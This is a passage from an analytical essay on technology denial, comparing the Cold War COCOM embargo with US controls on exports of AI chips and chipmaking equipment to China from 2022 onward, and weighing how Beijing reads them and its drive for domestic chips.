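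Instructions to diplomats are probably a better guide to what Soviet leaders wanted. Uri Bar-Noi, in Eloranta and Ojala's *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005), used Soviet and British archives to study trade between the two countries in the early 1950s. In April 1953, a month after Stalin's death, Moscow told its new ambassador in London that it would sell Britain more essential supplies if Britain relaxed its controls. Bar-Noi concludes that Stalin's successors sincerely wanted more trade, though it also suited their peace campaign. The British Foreign Office had dismissed a 1952 trade conference in Moscow as a propaganda stunt. The Soviets misjudged the British too. When Winston Churchill's government settled for a moderate revision of the embargo, Moscow took it as proof that the Americans had talked Churchill out of a radical revision, but he had never intended one.

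Mao (1958), in *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council*, claimed to senior officials that the embargo "benefits us a lot" because it forced China to solve its own problems. He compared the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to He Yingqin, the Nationalist general who stopped paying the Communist army 400,000 yuan a month during the war with Japan. The Communists then had to support themselves, and by Mao's account they ended up producing goods worth hundreds of times as much.

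Mao was addressing officials rather than the public, but he was also promoting the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced industrialization that led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. He needed his listeners to believe that China could do without foreign help. *Economic Cold War* (Zhang 2002) draws on American, British, Chinese and Russian documents and concludes that the embargo was partly responsible for the Great Leap. The embargo also led Beijing to demand more aid than Moscow thought feasible, and the resulting disputes helped end their alliance. If Zhang is right, the embargo hurt China badly, and Mao's private confidence was a poor measure of its effects.

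Neither man seems to have treated the embargo as new evidence of American intentions. Both already regarded the United States as an enemy, so their estimate of *p*, the chance that it was a sharer, was probably close to zero from the start, and another refusal could hardly lower it.

### Evasion and copying

Soviet leaders found many people willing to help them evade the embargo. Khrushchev told Mao that the German firm Krupp was selling the Soviet Union chemical plants that included embargoed equipment. Krupp had suggested a contract saying it would build this equipment to Soviet blueprints, although no such blueprints existed. From 1966 East Germany had a secret trading organization led by an officer of the Stasi, its security service. The organization ran about 180 front companies in the West and bought embargoed technology, among other things. The Soviet security service, the KGB, had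 a directorate for collecting Western science and technology. In 1981 and 1982 one of the directorate's officers, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about this work.

The most consequential case of copying was of computers. In 1964 the American company IBM announced the System/360, a family of large and small machines that could all run the same programs. Soviet planners wanted a similar family, which they called Ryad ("row"). V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, described in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* how they came to copy IBM's. The main attraction was software, because Soviet computers had little of it and nobody in the country was seriously trying to write a complete operating system. In January 1967 an official commission decided that Soviet engineers should reproduce a foreign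 design exactly, so that foreign programs would run on it.

Until the end of 1969, the Soviet government also explored licensing designs from Britain's ICL and West Germany's Siemens. The talks failed because the state did not provide the foreign currency in time and relations with the West were unstable. The American embargo kept IBM out of the Soviet market. But IBM had to publish detailed documentation for its customers around the world, and ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of its manuals. By the end of 1969, IBM's was the only design Soviet engineers had enough material on, so the government chose it.

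Levin describes the embargo as one reason among several. Moscow may also have decided to copy the System/360 earlier than he remembered. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review*, reported that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the decision about five years before its official date of December 1969. Bodrova and Kalinov (2025), in *How IBM Won*, place more of the blame on the Soviet state. They conclude from newly declassified documents that the leadership knew by 1967 that the gap with advanced countries was growing. They also conclude that it chose copying because ministries looked after their own interests and the government underestimated the importance of computers, and that it ignored alternatives that leading scientists had proposed.

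### What the embargo achieved

In 1968 the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson published the first comprehensive study of the embargo, *Western Economic Warfare, 1947–1967*. He argued that the embargo did little to weaken the Soviet bloc and encouraged autarky, the attempt to do without foreign trade. Bar-Noi's chapter also describes Moscow responding to the embargo by relying on its own production and binding Eastern Europe more closely to itself. If this is right, the embargo helped to create the closed and hostile economy that Western governments said they feared.

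But the Soviet Union had already pursued autarky in the 1930s, before the embargo. In *Red Globalization*, Sanchez-Sibony (2014) argues that the Soviet Union later moved toward the world economy much as other countries did. The approach to Britain in 1953 and Khrushchev's interest in American chemical plants fit that account. The embargo may have prolonged Soviet isolation without being its original cause.

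Michael Mastanduno, an American political scientist, gives COCOM more credit in *Economic Containment* (1992). He separates economic warfare, which is meant to weaken a rival's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which covers only goods of military importance. The allies cooperated best on a strategic embargo, and American leaders lost allied support when they pushed for more. On this view, COCOM's achievement was getting governments with different commercial interests to withhold militarily useful technology for decades. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Mastanduno mainly studies cooperation among the allies, while Adler-Karlsson was more concerned with the effect on the Soviet bloc.

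Mastanduno's distinction also helps us judge motives. A leader acting from fear has reason to withhold submarine technology, but less reason to hold back an entire economy. The 1954 cuts to the Soviet list were therefore mild evidence that the West was acting from fear, though it was mostly the allies who wanted them.

Historians have not agreed on how much money the Soviet Union lost because of the embargo or how many years it was delayed. Broadberry and Harrison's survey of three centuries of cases, *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (2025), explains part of the difficulty. Much else usually changes during a conflict, and the target adapts. Adapting is itself expensive, so an embargo may do damage even if the target evades it. Ryad gives a rough idea of the delay in the computer industry. The first Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 appeared in the early 1970s, about seven years after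 IBM began delivering the originals, and by then IBM had moved on to the System/370. The embargo caused some of that delay, but so did arguments between ministries and the government's failure to buy licenses.

### How denial ended

China's access improved in the 1980s while the Soviet Union's worsened. When the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed West German and French officials in the late 1970s, they were already worried about a new China differential, this time in China's favor. The Germans feared that COCOM might collapse if it stopped treating all communist countries alike. COCOM survived, and in 1985 its members agreed to handle exceptions for China faster.

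The easing shows that American denial need not be permanent, even toward a communist state that has fought American troops. Washington acted out of strategic interest rather than to keep a promise. China had broken with Moscow, and the United States and China now both saw the Soviet Union as their main enemy. The Communist Party still ruled China, so the better treatment came from China's strategic position. Access continued to depend on political relations, and the United States opposed any further easing after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. China has no obvious way to gain similar treatment today, because the United States does not face a stronger rival against which it needs Chinese help.

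The Soviet Union's case is closer to a lead-then-share strategy, since the United States relaxed its controls after winning the Cold War. COCOM closed in March 1994, and Russia became a founding member of its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1996. Both changes came after the Soviet state had ceased to exist. An optimist could still count them as evidence that the United States opens up once it feels safe, but Chinese leaders who hear Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" may reasonably conclude that access would require their own removal from power.

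### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

The COCOM embargo can show only how governments start and stop withholding technology from a rival, and how the rival explains it. It cannot show whether the United States would keep a promise to share technology after gaining a secure lead, because COCOM's members never made Moscow or Beijing such a promise.

Economic ties were also much weaker. In 1981, Holliday and Hardt described American trade with China as small relative to total US foreign trade, even after a rapid increase. Gray's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* contrasts the China differential with the present controls, which followed decades of economic integration. Denying China technology now costs American companies more, and China has more ways to retaliate.

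Allied governments could undermine COCOM's rules by approving sales, as Britain did in 1957. The supply of advanced AI chips depends on a handful of companies, and American rules apply to chips made abroad, so a change of policy by a single ally would probably matter less unless that ally was Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. Advanced chips are also harder to copy. Soviet engineers could reproduce the System/360 largely from manuals and a few machines, but the plans for an Nvidia chip are of limited use to a country that cannot buy the equipment to manufacture it. A few smuggled milling machines were enough to make propellers for many submarines, whereas training the most powerful AI models takes very large numbers of chips.

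The biggest difference from the Cold War may be the stakes. Khrushchev told Dillon that continued discrimination would be regrettable but would not disturb the Soviet Union. He could say so because Soviet nuclear weapons protected the country no matter how far its computers fell behind. China also has nuclear weapons, but in the 2024 version of Amodei's plan, the democracies use their lead in AI to gain military superiority. If Chinese leaders think AI could undermine their deterrent, they have less reason than Khrushchev did to wait for relations to improve.

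## The chip controls on China from 2022 to 2024

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced new controls on China covering powerful AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. Unlike COCOM, which could act only when every member agreed, BIS needed no other government's consent, although Washington later persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, partly because companies kept finding legal ways around them.

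### What the rules prohibited

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, about 30 percent of an H100's, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

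A chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the links. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the company sold Chinese customers versions of its A100 and H100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, named the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the new limits to enable AI, she would "control it the very next day".

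Nvidia still made another chip for China, the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but kept fast memory and links.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | License needed | License needed |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | No license | License needed |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | License needed | License needed |
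| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | No license | License needed |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | No license | No license |

The H20 fell just outside the 2023 rule's restrictions. The rule introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip needed a license if its TPP was 4,800 or more, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Exporters could ship chips in a band below those limits only after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. For chips with a density of 3.2 or more, this band also began at a TPP of 1,600, as the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). For less dense chips like the H20, with a density of about 2.9, it began at 2,400. BIS exempted most chips for consumer products.

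The rules on manufacturing were just as important. From 2022, suppliers needed a license to equip a Chinese factory that made logic chips, the kind that do calculations, at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. (These figures refer to generations of manufacturing technology, with lower numbers being newer.) Similar limits applied to memory chips. According to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), license applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for factories owned by multinationals were reviewed case by case. Americans also needed a license to help these factories develop or produce advanced chips.

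In December 2024 BIS added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to its export controls. It also put 140 more organizations, most of them Chinese, on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the speed of modern HBM at 3,350 gigabytes per second, compared with 25 for conventional memory. Two South Korean companies and one American company supplied the whole market in 2023, and Huawei's best AI processors depended on memory from one of them, Samsung.

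BIS's foreign direct product rules apply American law to many goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 BIS used one of these rules to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips. It applied similar rules to advanced chips for all of China in 2022, and to certain foreign chipmaking machines in 2024, including those with even one American chip. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China have also needed a license to receive controlled chips at their subsidiaries anywhere in the world.

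### A small yard and the largest possible lead

BIS justified the 2022 rule on military and human rights grounds. It said China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions, and track its own citizens. It also acknowledged that the equipment used to make advanced computing chips produces chips for communications, health care and transportation.

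Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had set a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022). He said the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead. It now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

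The switch from a sliding scale to a fixed limit matters more as time passes. A sliding scale would let China buy better chips as the best chips improved, whereas under a fixed limit the gap grows even if BIS writes no new rules. The H100 had 3.3 times the total processing performance (TPP) allowed in 2022. If TPP doubled every two years and the limit stayed at 4,800, the best chips would have about 13 times the permitted amount by 2026.

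The administration's slogan was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), Sullivan described the controls as covering a narrow slice of technology. A rival could find that reassuring because it limits what can be restricted. Seeking the largest possible lead sets no such limit, since any Chinese progress reduces the lead and becomes a reason for another restriction.

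A government could consistently restrict only a few technologies while seeking the largest possible lead in them. But Sullivan had called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" across technology. If chips affect progress in every other field, controls on chips alone have very broad effects.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst who advises companies on China, argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the "small yard" of restricted technologies also grew, because treating computing, biotechnology and green technology as security matters brought entire supply chains into it. He says BIS set the threshold for advanced chips in the wrong place from the start, since in 2022 it counted 16- and 14-nanometer chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already at 7 and 5. By his account, nobody had done a cost-benefit analysis, and officials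 still cannot say how much the controls have improved security.

His criticism of the 16-nanometer line is stronger than his claim about the breadth of the policy. Sullivan named three families of technology as priorities, but he demanded the largest possible lead only for the most foundational technologies, and none of the three rules restricted wind turbines or batteries. Much of the expansion also served to enforce existing controls. CSIS describes an advanced factory and an older one, both belonging to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, that were connected by an overhead track carrying silicon wafers, so BIS could hardly restrict exports to one while allowing them to the other.

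The December 2024 package is harder to explain as enforcement. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), BIS used the "small yard, high fence" slogan and listed two main objectives: to slow China's development of AI that could change warfare, and to impair its development of its own chip industry. The second objective was not entirely new, since BIS had written in 2022 that China's ability to make advanced chips at home would be contrary to American interests, but by 2024 it was a headline aim.

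### How China read them

Chinese officials responded the next day. The Associated Press's *China lashes out at latest US export controls on chips* quotes Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, as saying that the United States was abusing export controls to maintain its "sci-tech hegemony". She added that the United States would not be able to stop China's development, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Says US Semiconductor Export Controls Are "Self-Blockade and Self-Harm"*. A week later, according to a ministry transcript, she accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises". This differs slightly from her first accusation, because a country can overstretch a legitimate security concern, whereas the charge of seeking hegemony implies that there was none.

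Chinese state media favored the harsher explanation of the controls. Experts told China Daily that the rules were part of a systematic push to contain China's technological rise, at the expense of chip companies everywhere, including American ones. Lamb (2022), an Oxford-trained commentator writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, treated Sullivan's remarks on keeping America's technological lead as part of a strategy shaped by a Cold War mentality. In March 2023, Xi Jinping told members of a political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China in every respect. Xi was talking about much more than chips, but his remarks made containment the official explanation at the highest level.

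Beijing's position has barely changed since. In July 2026, senators were preparing to add three bills restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defense bill. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded by telling the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. Liu also said that supply chains result from the law of the market and the choices of businesses, which Mao Ning had said in almost the same words in October 2022.

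Chinese officials have repeated the same sentence for four years. It is an official talking point, and so is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Khrushchev's private remarks to Mao Zedong show how far a leader's private views can differ from public statements. The Chinese statements do show which interpretation of the controls Beijing wants others to accept, and Chinese leaders would find it awkward to abandon that interpretation if Washington later offered to share AI's benefits.

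### Weapons or development

The US government says the controls are aimed at weapons and surveillance, and that any harm to China's economy is a side effect. Chinese officials say the target is China's development and security is the excuse. BIS applied the controls to the whole country and tried to stop China from making its own substitutes. This fits a policy aimed at development better than one aimed at weapons, which should concentrate on military buyers and dangerous uses.

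But this also fits the American account if civilian technology in China reliably reaches the army. Sullivan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China has no meaningful separation between military and civilian work, so civilian breakthroughs directly help its national security efforts. If he is right, the United States can't slow China's weapons programs without slowing its development, and the two accounts describe the same policy. The same argument could also justify withholding almost any useful technology.

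In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Triolo disputes the premise. He says that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian, with few or no links to the military, and that American policymakers almost never acknowledge what AI could do for Chinese health care or climate research. He may be right about those companies today, but a cautious government would still worry about what the military could demand from them later.

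### What a sharer would have done

The strongest American defense is that the controls are not evidence of what the United States would do after winning the AI race. A leading country that meant to share AI's benefits would still deny chips to a military rival now, because it can share on its own terms only if it stays ahead. It also cannot recall a chip after delivery or easily see who is using it, and BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China.

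The United States had also tried narrower controls. Before 2020 it let Chinese military companies buy some dual-use goods without a license if the purpose was nonmilitary, and it blacklisted companies one at a time. The blacklist did not stop every sale. In 2025 the American company Cadence pleaded guilty to selling chip-design software to a Chinese military university that BIS had blacklisted in 2015 over supercomputers linked to nuclear work. If a government that intended to share AI's benefits and one that intended to withhold them would both have responded with a nationwide ban, the ban is little evidence of which intention the United States had.

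The question about cost, one of the four for judging a policy, does little to challenge this defense. Triolo cites a New York Fed study that found significant costs for the firms whose technology the controls protect, but either type of leader would have accepted those costs.

The breadth of the denial is a more serious problem, because BIS applied the controls to a whole country and made no general exception for hospitals or drug laboratories. But it mostly denied China the means to build frontier AI rather than the benefits of AI. Chinese buyers could still get consumer chips and less powerful AI chips, and the three rules did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in American data centers. A government that wanted to keep AI's benefits from Chinese patients would probably have started by restricting those rentals. The choice of what to deny therefore fits fear of a military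 rival better than general hostility, although Washington could later withdraw all of the remaining access.

The ban on chipmaking equipment adds little evidence beyond the chip ban itself. A country that meant to share AI's benefits but still banned chips would probably have banned the equipment too, since China could otherwise make the chips itself. The open-ended aim of keeping the largest possible lead is better evidence. Chris McGuire, who worked on China and technology in the Biden White House, defended that aim in a 2026 podcast interview, Mallaby's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. He said that it should be enduring American policy and that being further ahead is always better. He also said that the administration considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea, because it thought a large American advantage was much safer and did not expect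 China to cooperate in good faith.

McGuire was speaking for himself by then, and he still favored talks with China on safety. But a strategy of leading first and sharing later needs a point at which the lead is secure and sharing begins, and that point never comes if a larger lead is always better. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sharer would aim for the largest possible lead half the time and a withholder 90 percent of the time. In the earlier example, whose figures were also invented, chip denial lowered the rival's belief that it faced a sharer from 0.30 to 0.27. Learning of this aim from Sullivan's sentence would lower it further, to about 0.17, a larger drop than the chip ban caused.

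BIS can lift the controls at any time, and the United States has since allowed some of the sales it had blocked. That counts against the idea that the exclusion is permanent. But none of the three rules set out what China would have to do to regain access, and China cannot recover the years it loses in the meantime. If BIS succeeded in impairing China's chip industry, China would also depend more on whatever access the United States later chose to give.

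### Treating China as a pariah in one field

Some critics also argue that the controls left China with less to lose by committing an act of aggression. Governments usually reserve sweeping bans on civilian technology for states they treat as pariahs, such as North Korea, or Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Fear of joining that group gives other states a reason not to start wars. In these critics' view, the United States gave China part of a pariah's treatment even though China had committed no such act.

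Suppose normal trade is worth 100 to China, advanced chips account for 10 of that, and invading Taiwan would end all of it. China would have lost 100 by invading before the controls and 90 afterward, so on these figures the controls slightly weaken deterrence. The evidence from 2022 to 2024 suggests that China still had a great deal to lose. Americans bought more than $400 billion of Chinese goods a year. China could also see from Russia's case how much further restrictions could go, since Sullivan had described those on Russia as the most stringent ever placed on a major economy.

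The objection is stronger if chips are worth much more than 10, as supporters of the controls believe. If AI will decide which country is more powerful, a ban on the chips it needs removes much of what China gains from good relations, and with it much of this reason for restraint. A war over Taiwan would probably also stop TSMC's factories from working. China would lose less from that if it were already barred from buying their best chips, and it might welcome the damage to its rival. Triolo warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips made there.

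No such attack has happened, so the argument remains a forecast. China's most visible response has been economic. It replied to the December 2024 rules by announcing a ban in principle on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). China would have had more reason not to retaliate if it had still hoped to buy the best American chips. But trading powers often retaliate in kind, and a ban on mineral exports is far less serious than the military aggression that the critics fear.

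## China's drive for its own chips

Beijing's spending and purchasing decisions are better evidence of what it believes than its public complaints about the controls, which are talking points. The Chinese government has been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014, and in 2025 and 2026 it also discouraged or blocked purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell. Both policies are expensive, and a government that expected reliable access to American technology would have much less reason to adopt them.

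### Expected access and present trade

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, set out his trade expectations theory in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). According to Snyder's summary in *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2015), Copeland argues that trade's effect on the risk of war depends on what states expect from future trade, and on whether they think it will benefit them or make them vulnerable. Earlier, liberal theorists had argued that trade prevents war because both sides would lose its benefits by fighting. Realists had argued that trade can cause war because a state that depends on foreign goods is vulnerable.

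A state that depends on imports has good reason to stay peaceful if it expects trade to continue. If it expects its supplier to cut it off, it may take a harder line while it is still strong, even if trade is booming, because it foresees its own decline. Japan is the best-known case. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and it went to war with the United States that December.

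An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to chips. Suppose relying on American chips is worth 10 to China if access lasts, but −20 if the United States cuts off the supply after Chinese companies come to depend on it. Using inferior Chinese chips is worth 2 either way. If *q* is the probability that access lasts, relying on American chips is worth 10*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 30*q* − 20, which is more than 2 only if *q* is above about 0.73. A government that puts *q* at 0.6 will therefore prefer its own chips, even if the United States is offering better ones this year.

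Copeland's theory is hard to test because nobody can observe an expectation directly. One contributor to a roundtable on Copeland's book at H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians, agreed that economic issues are central to world politics but had concerns about his theory and research design. Copeland was also trying to explain war, but a country that fears losing a supplier can instead spend money to need it less, as China has mostly done.

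### Money, factories and chips

China will have put well over $150 billion into its chip industry between 2014 and 2030, or roughly $9 billion a year, according to an American industry estimate in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The best-known part is a national investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang runs both the party's science commission, created in 2023, and the group that steers research money to chip bottlenecks.

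Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Their TPP, calculated from the speeds the two companies have published, compares as follows.

| Chip | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 960 (planned) | 16,000 |

The Ascend 960 would roughly match the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. At its annual conference in September 2026, it presented a design for connecting a million processors and brought the training version of the 960 forward by nine months (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

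Manufacturing is the bottleneck. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints fine circuits with older equipment by exposing each layer several times. It reached 7 nanometers this way in 2022, sooner than experts had expected, but the extra steps make production slower and more expensive. CSIS projected that Huawei would produce 1.9 million AI processors in 2024 and 2025 combined. Many of them used component chips made in Taiwan, because Huawei had obtained about 2 million from TSMC through shell companies. If the analysis Anthropic cites is right, Huawei's output in 2026 is only 4 percent of Nvidia's in total TPP.

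Memory is another constraint. China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, had a record year in 2026, but no Chinese manufacturer yet produces high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei sells processors with its own brand of this memory but has not named the supplier.

Progress on all of this depends on chipmaking equipment. Chinese spending on it rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, although total investment in chips dipped. CSIS describes a Huawei effort to build an EUV machine that aims for volume production by 2027. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that would make China over 70 percent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser, a technology analyst, told The Cipher Brief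 that this date might be realistic for older kinds of chips but not for the processors that train AI.

These investments are some evidence about *p*, the chance that the United States would share after winning, as well as about *q*. The two can differ, since Beijing could expect to be denied access for years and still believe that the United States would share after winning. But a domestic EUV industry will bring benefits mainly in the 2030s, and a government that expected generous access to AI by then would have less reason to build one.

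### Turning away Nvidia

In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found the remark insulting and that it helped turn them against Nvidia's H20 chip. Over the next few months, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, told them to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip designed for China, and ordered state-funded data centers to use Chinese chips.

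In 2026 Washington began to license the H200, a much better chip, and Beijing restricted that too. Beijing relented slightly in July, when officials told leading AI companies that they could apply to buy limited numbers. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts the planned total at under 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips and still meant to become self-sufficient. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors to run finished models.

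By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Later that month, Nvidia stopped shipping the licensed chips, after selling $2.4 billion worth in one quarter. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so the halt is poor evidence of what Beijing wanted.

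The chips in Hong Kong give an idea of how much computing power China loses through the refusal. By TPP, 600,000 H200s equal about 790,000 of Huawei's 910C processors, more than two fifths of the number CSIS projected Huawei would make in two years. Chinese companies clearly wanted the H200s. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier.

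The refusal is informative in the same way as Spence's diploma, even if Beijing never meant it as a signal. China gives up training capacity and gains customers for its own chip industry, a trade that would benefit it less if it were confident of future access than if it expected a cutoff and would need that industry.

### Other reasons to refuse

Beijing might have refused the chips even if it had expected access to last. It may, for instance, have turned down the H200 to bargain for Nvidia's newer chips or chipmaking equipment. Officials can lift an import restriction in a day, so bluffing with a short refusal would do China little harm. Bargaining explains the spending less well, because China has put that money into factories and research over twelve years and cannot get it back if Washington makes a better offer.

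Protecting Chinese chipmakers is a more plausible motive. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, says in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. The restrictions closely fit this motive because they let in some chips for training, where Chinese processors are weakest, and reserve the running of models for domestic suppliers. Many governments have protected young industries without fearing an embargo.

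Protecting Chinese chipmakers also explains why Beijing left 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, when a buyer driven only by fear of a cutoff should hoard them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing also required companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. The United States can reach the chips more easily there. These decisions make sense if officials think a flood of Nvidia chips would do more harm to Huawei's sales than the extra computing power would do good. They might still think so because they expect a cutoff later, so the two motives overlap.

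Chinese officials have also said that Nvidia's chips may contain hidden functions. Fear of surveillance would explain why they prefer Chinese processors for running models, which handle users' data, and why they worry less about chips abroad. It explains less well why they let ByteDance and Tencent import 10,000 of Nvidia's chips each. A government that suspects its supplier of spying is also unlikely to trust that supplier's promises.

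China has several plausible motives for refusing the chips, so the refusal is only moderate evidence that Beijing expects a cutoff. Suppose, with invented figures, that China would refuse the chips 90 percent of the time if it expected a cutoff and 50 percent of the time if it did not. An observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that Beijing expects a cutoff should then raise that estimate to 64 percent.

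Chinese companies seem to have judged differently. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that needs no special permission from Washington, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. They may trust American supply more than the Chinese government does, or they may be planning only for the next year. Copeland's theory treats a state as a single actor with one set of expectations, but China does not behave like a single actor on chips.

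### What the controls added

The drive for self-reliance began long before October 2022. China set up the first Big Fund in 2014 and the following year announced Made in China 2025, a program that aimed to supply 70 percent of core components and materials domestically by 2025. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks, and survived because President Trump agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. In May 2018 Xi told Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. Beijing's estimate of *q* was therefore probably already low in 2018, four years before the chip controls.

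The growth of the Big Fund suggests that the 2022 controls explain a modest part of its 2024 spending. The 2019 round was 47 percent larger than the first, and the same growth again would have produced about 300 billion yuan in 2024. The actual figure was 344 billion, about 15 percent more than that and about as much as the two earlier rounds together. This is a rough test, because two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the 2019 round may itself have been a reaction to US restrictions on ZTE.

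Patent studies don't show a clear boost to Chinese innovation either. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in restricted and unrestricted fields before and after the American restrictions, by applicants' country. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields relative to unrestricted ones, while applications by Chinese companies and by other foreigners showed no significant decline. Chinese technology companies filed fewer patents abroad. The study tentatively suggests that losing American customers had weakened their incentive to innovate, whereas critics of the controls usually claim that the controls strengthen it. Patents are an imperfect measure because companies file them where they hope to sell. Applications also usually take about 18 months to become public, so a study from early 2025 could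 capture little of the effect of the later controls.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) finds a longer trend toward independence, with Chinese inventors increasingly relying on Chinese research. It matches scientific phrases to link 6.7 million Chinese patents to the papers they probably draw on, then measures how much of the science came from each country. The trend doesn't show whether the controls sped it up, and access to scientific ideas is not what stops SMIC from making better chips.

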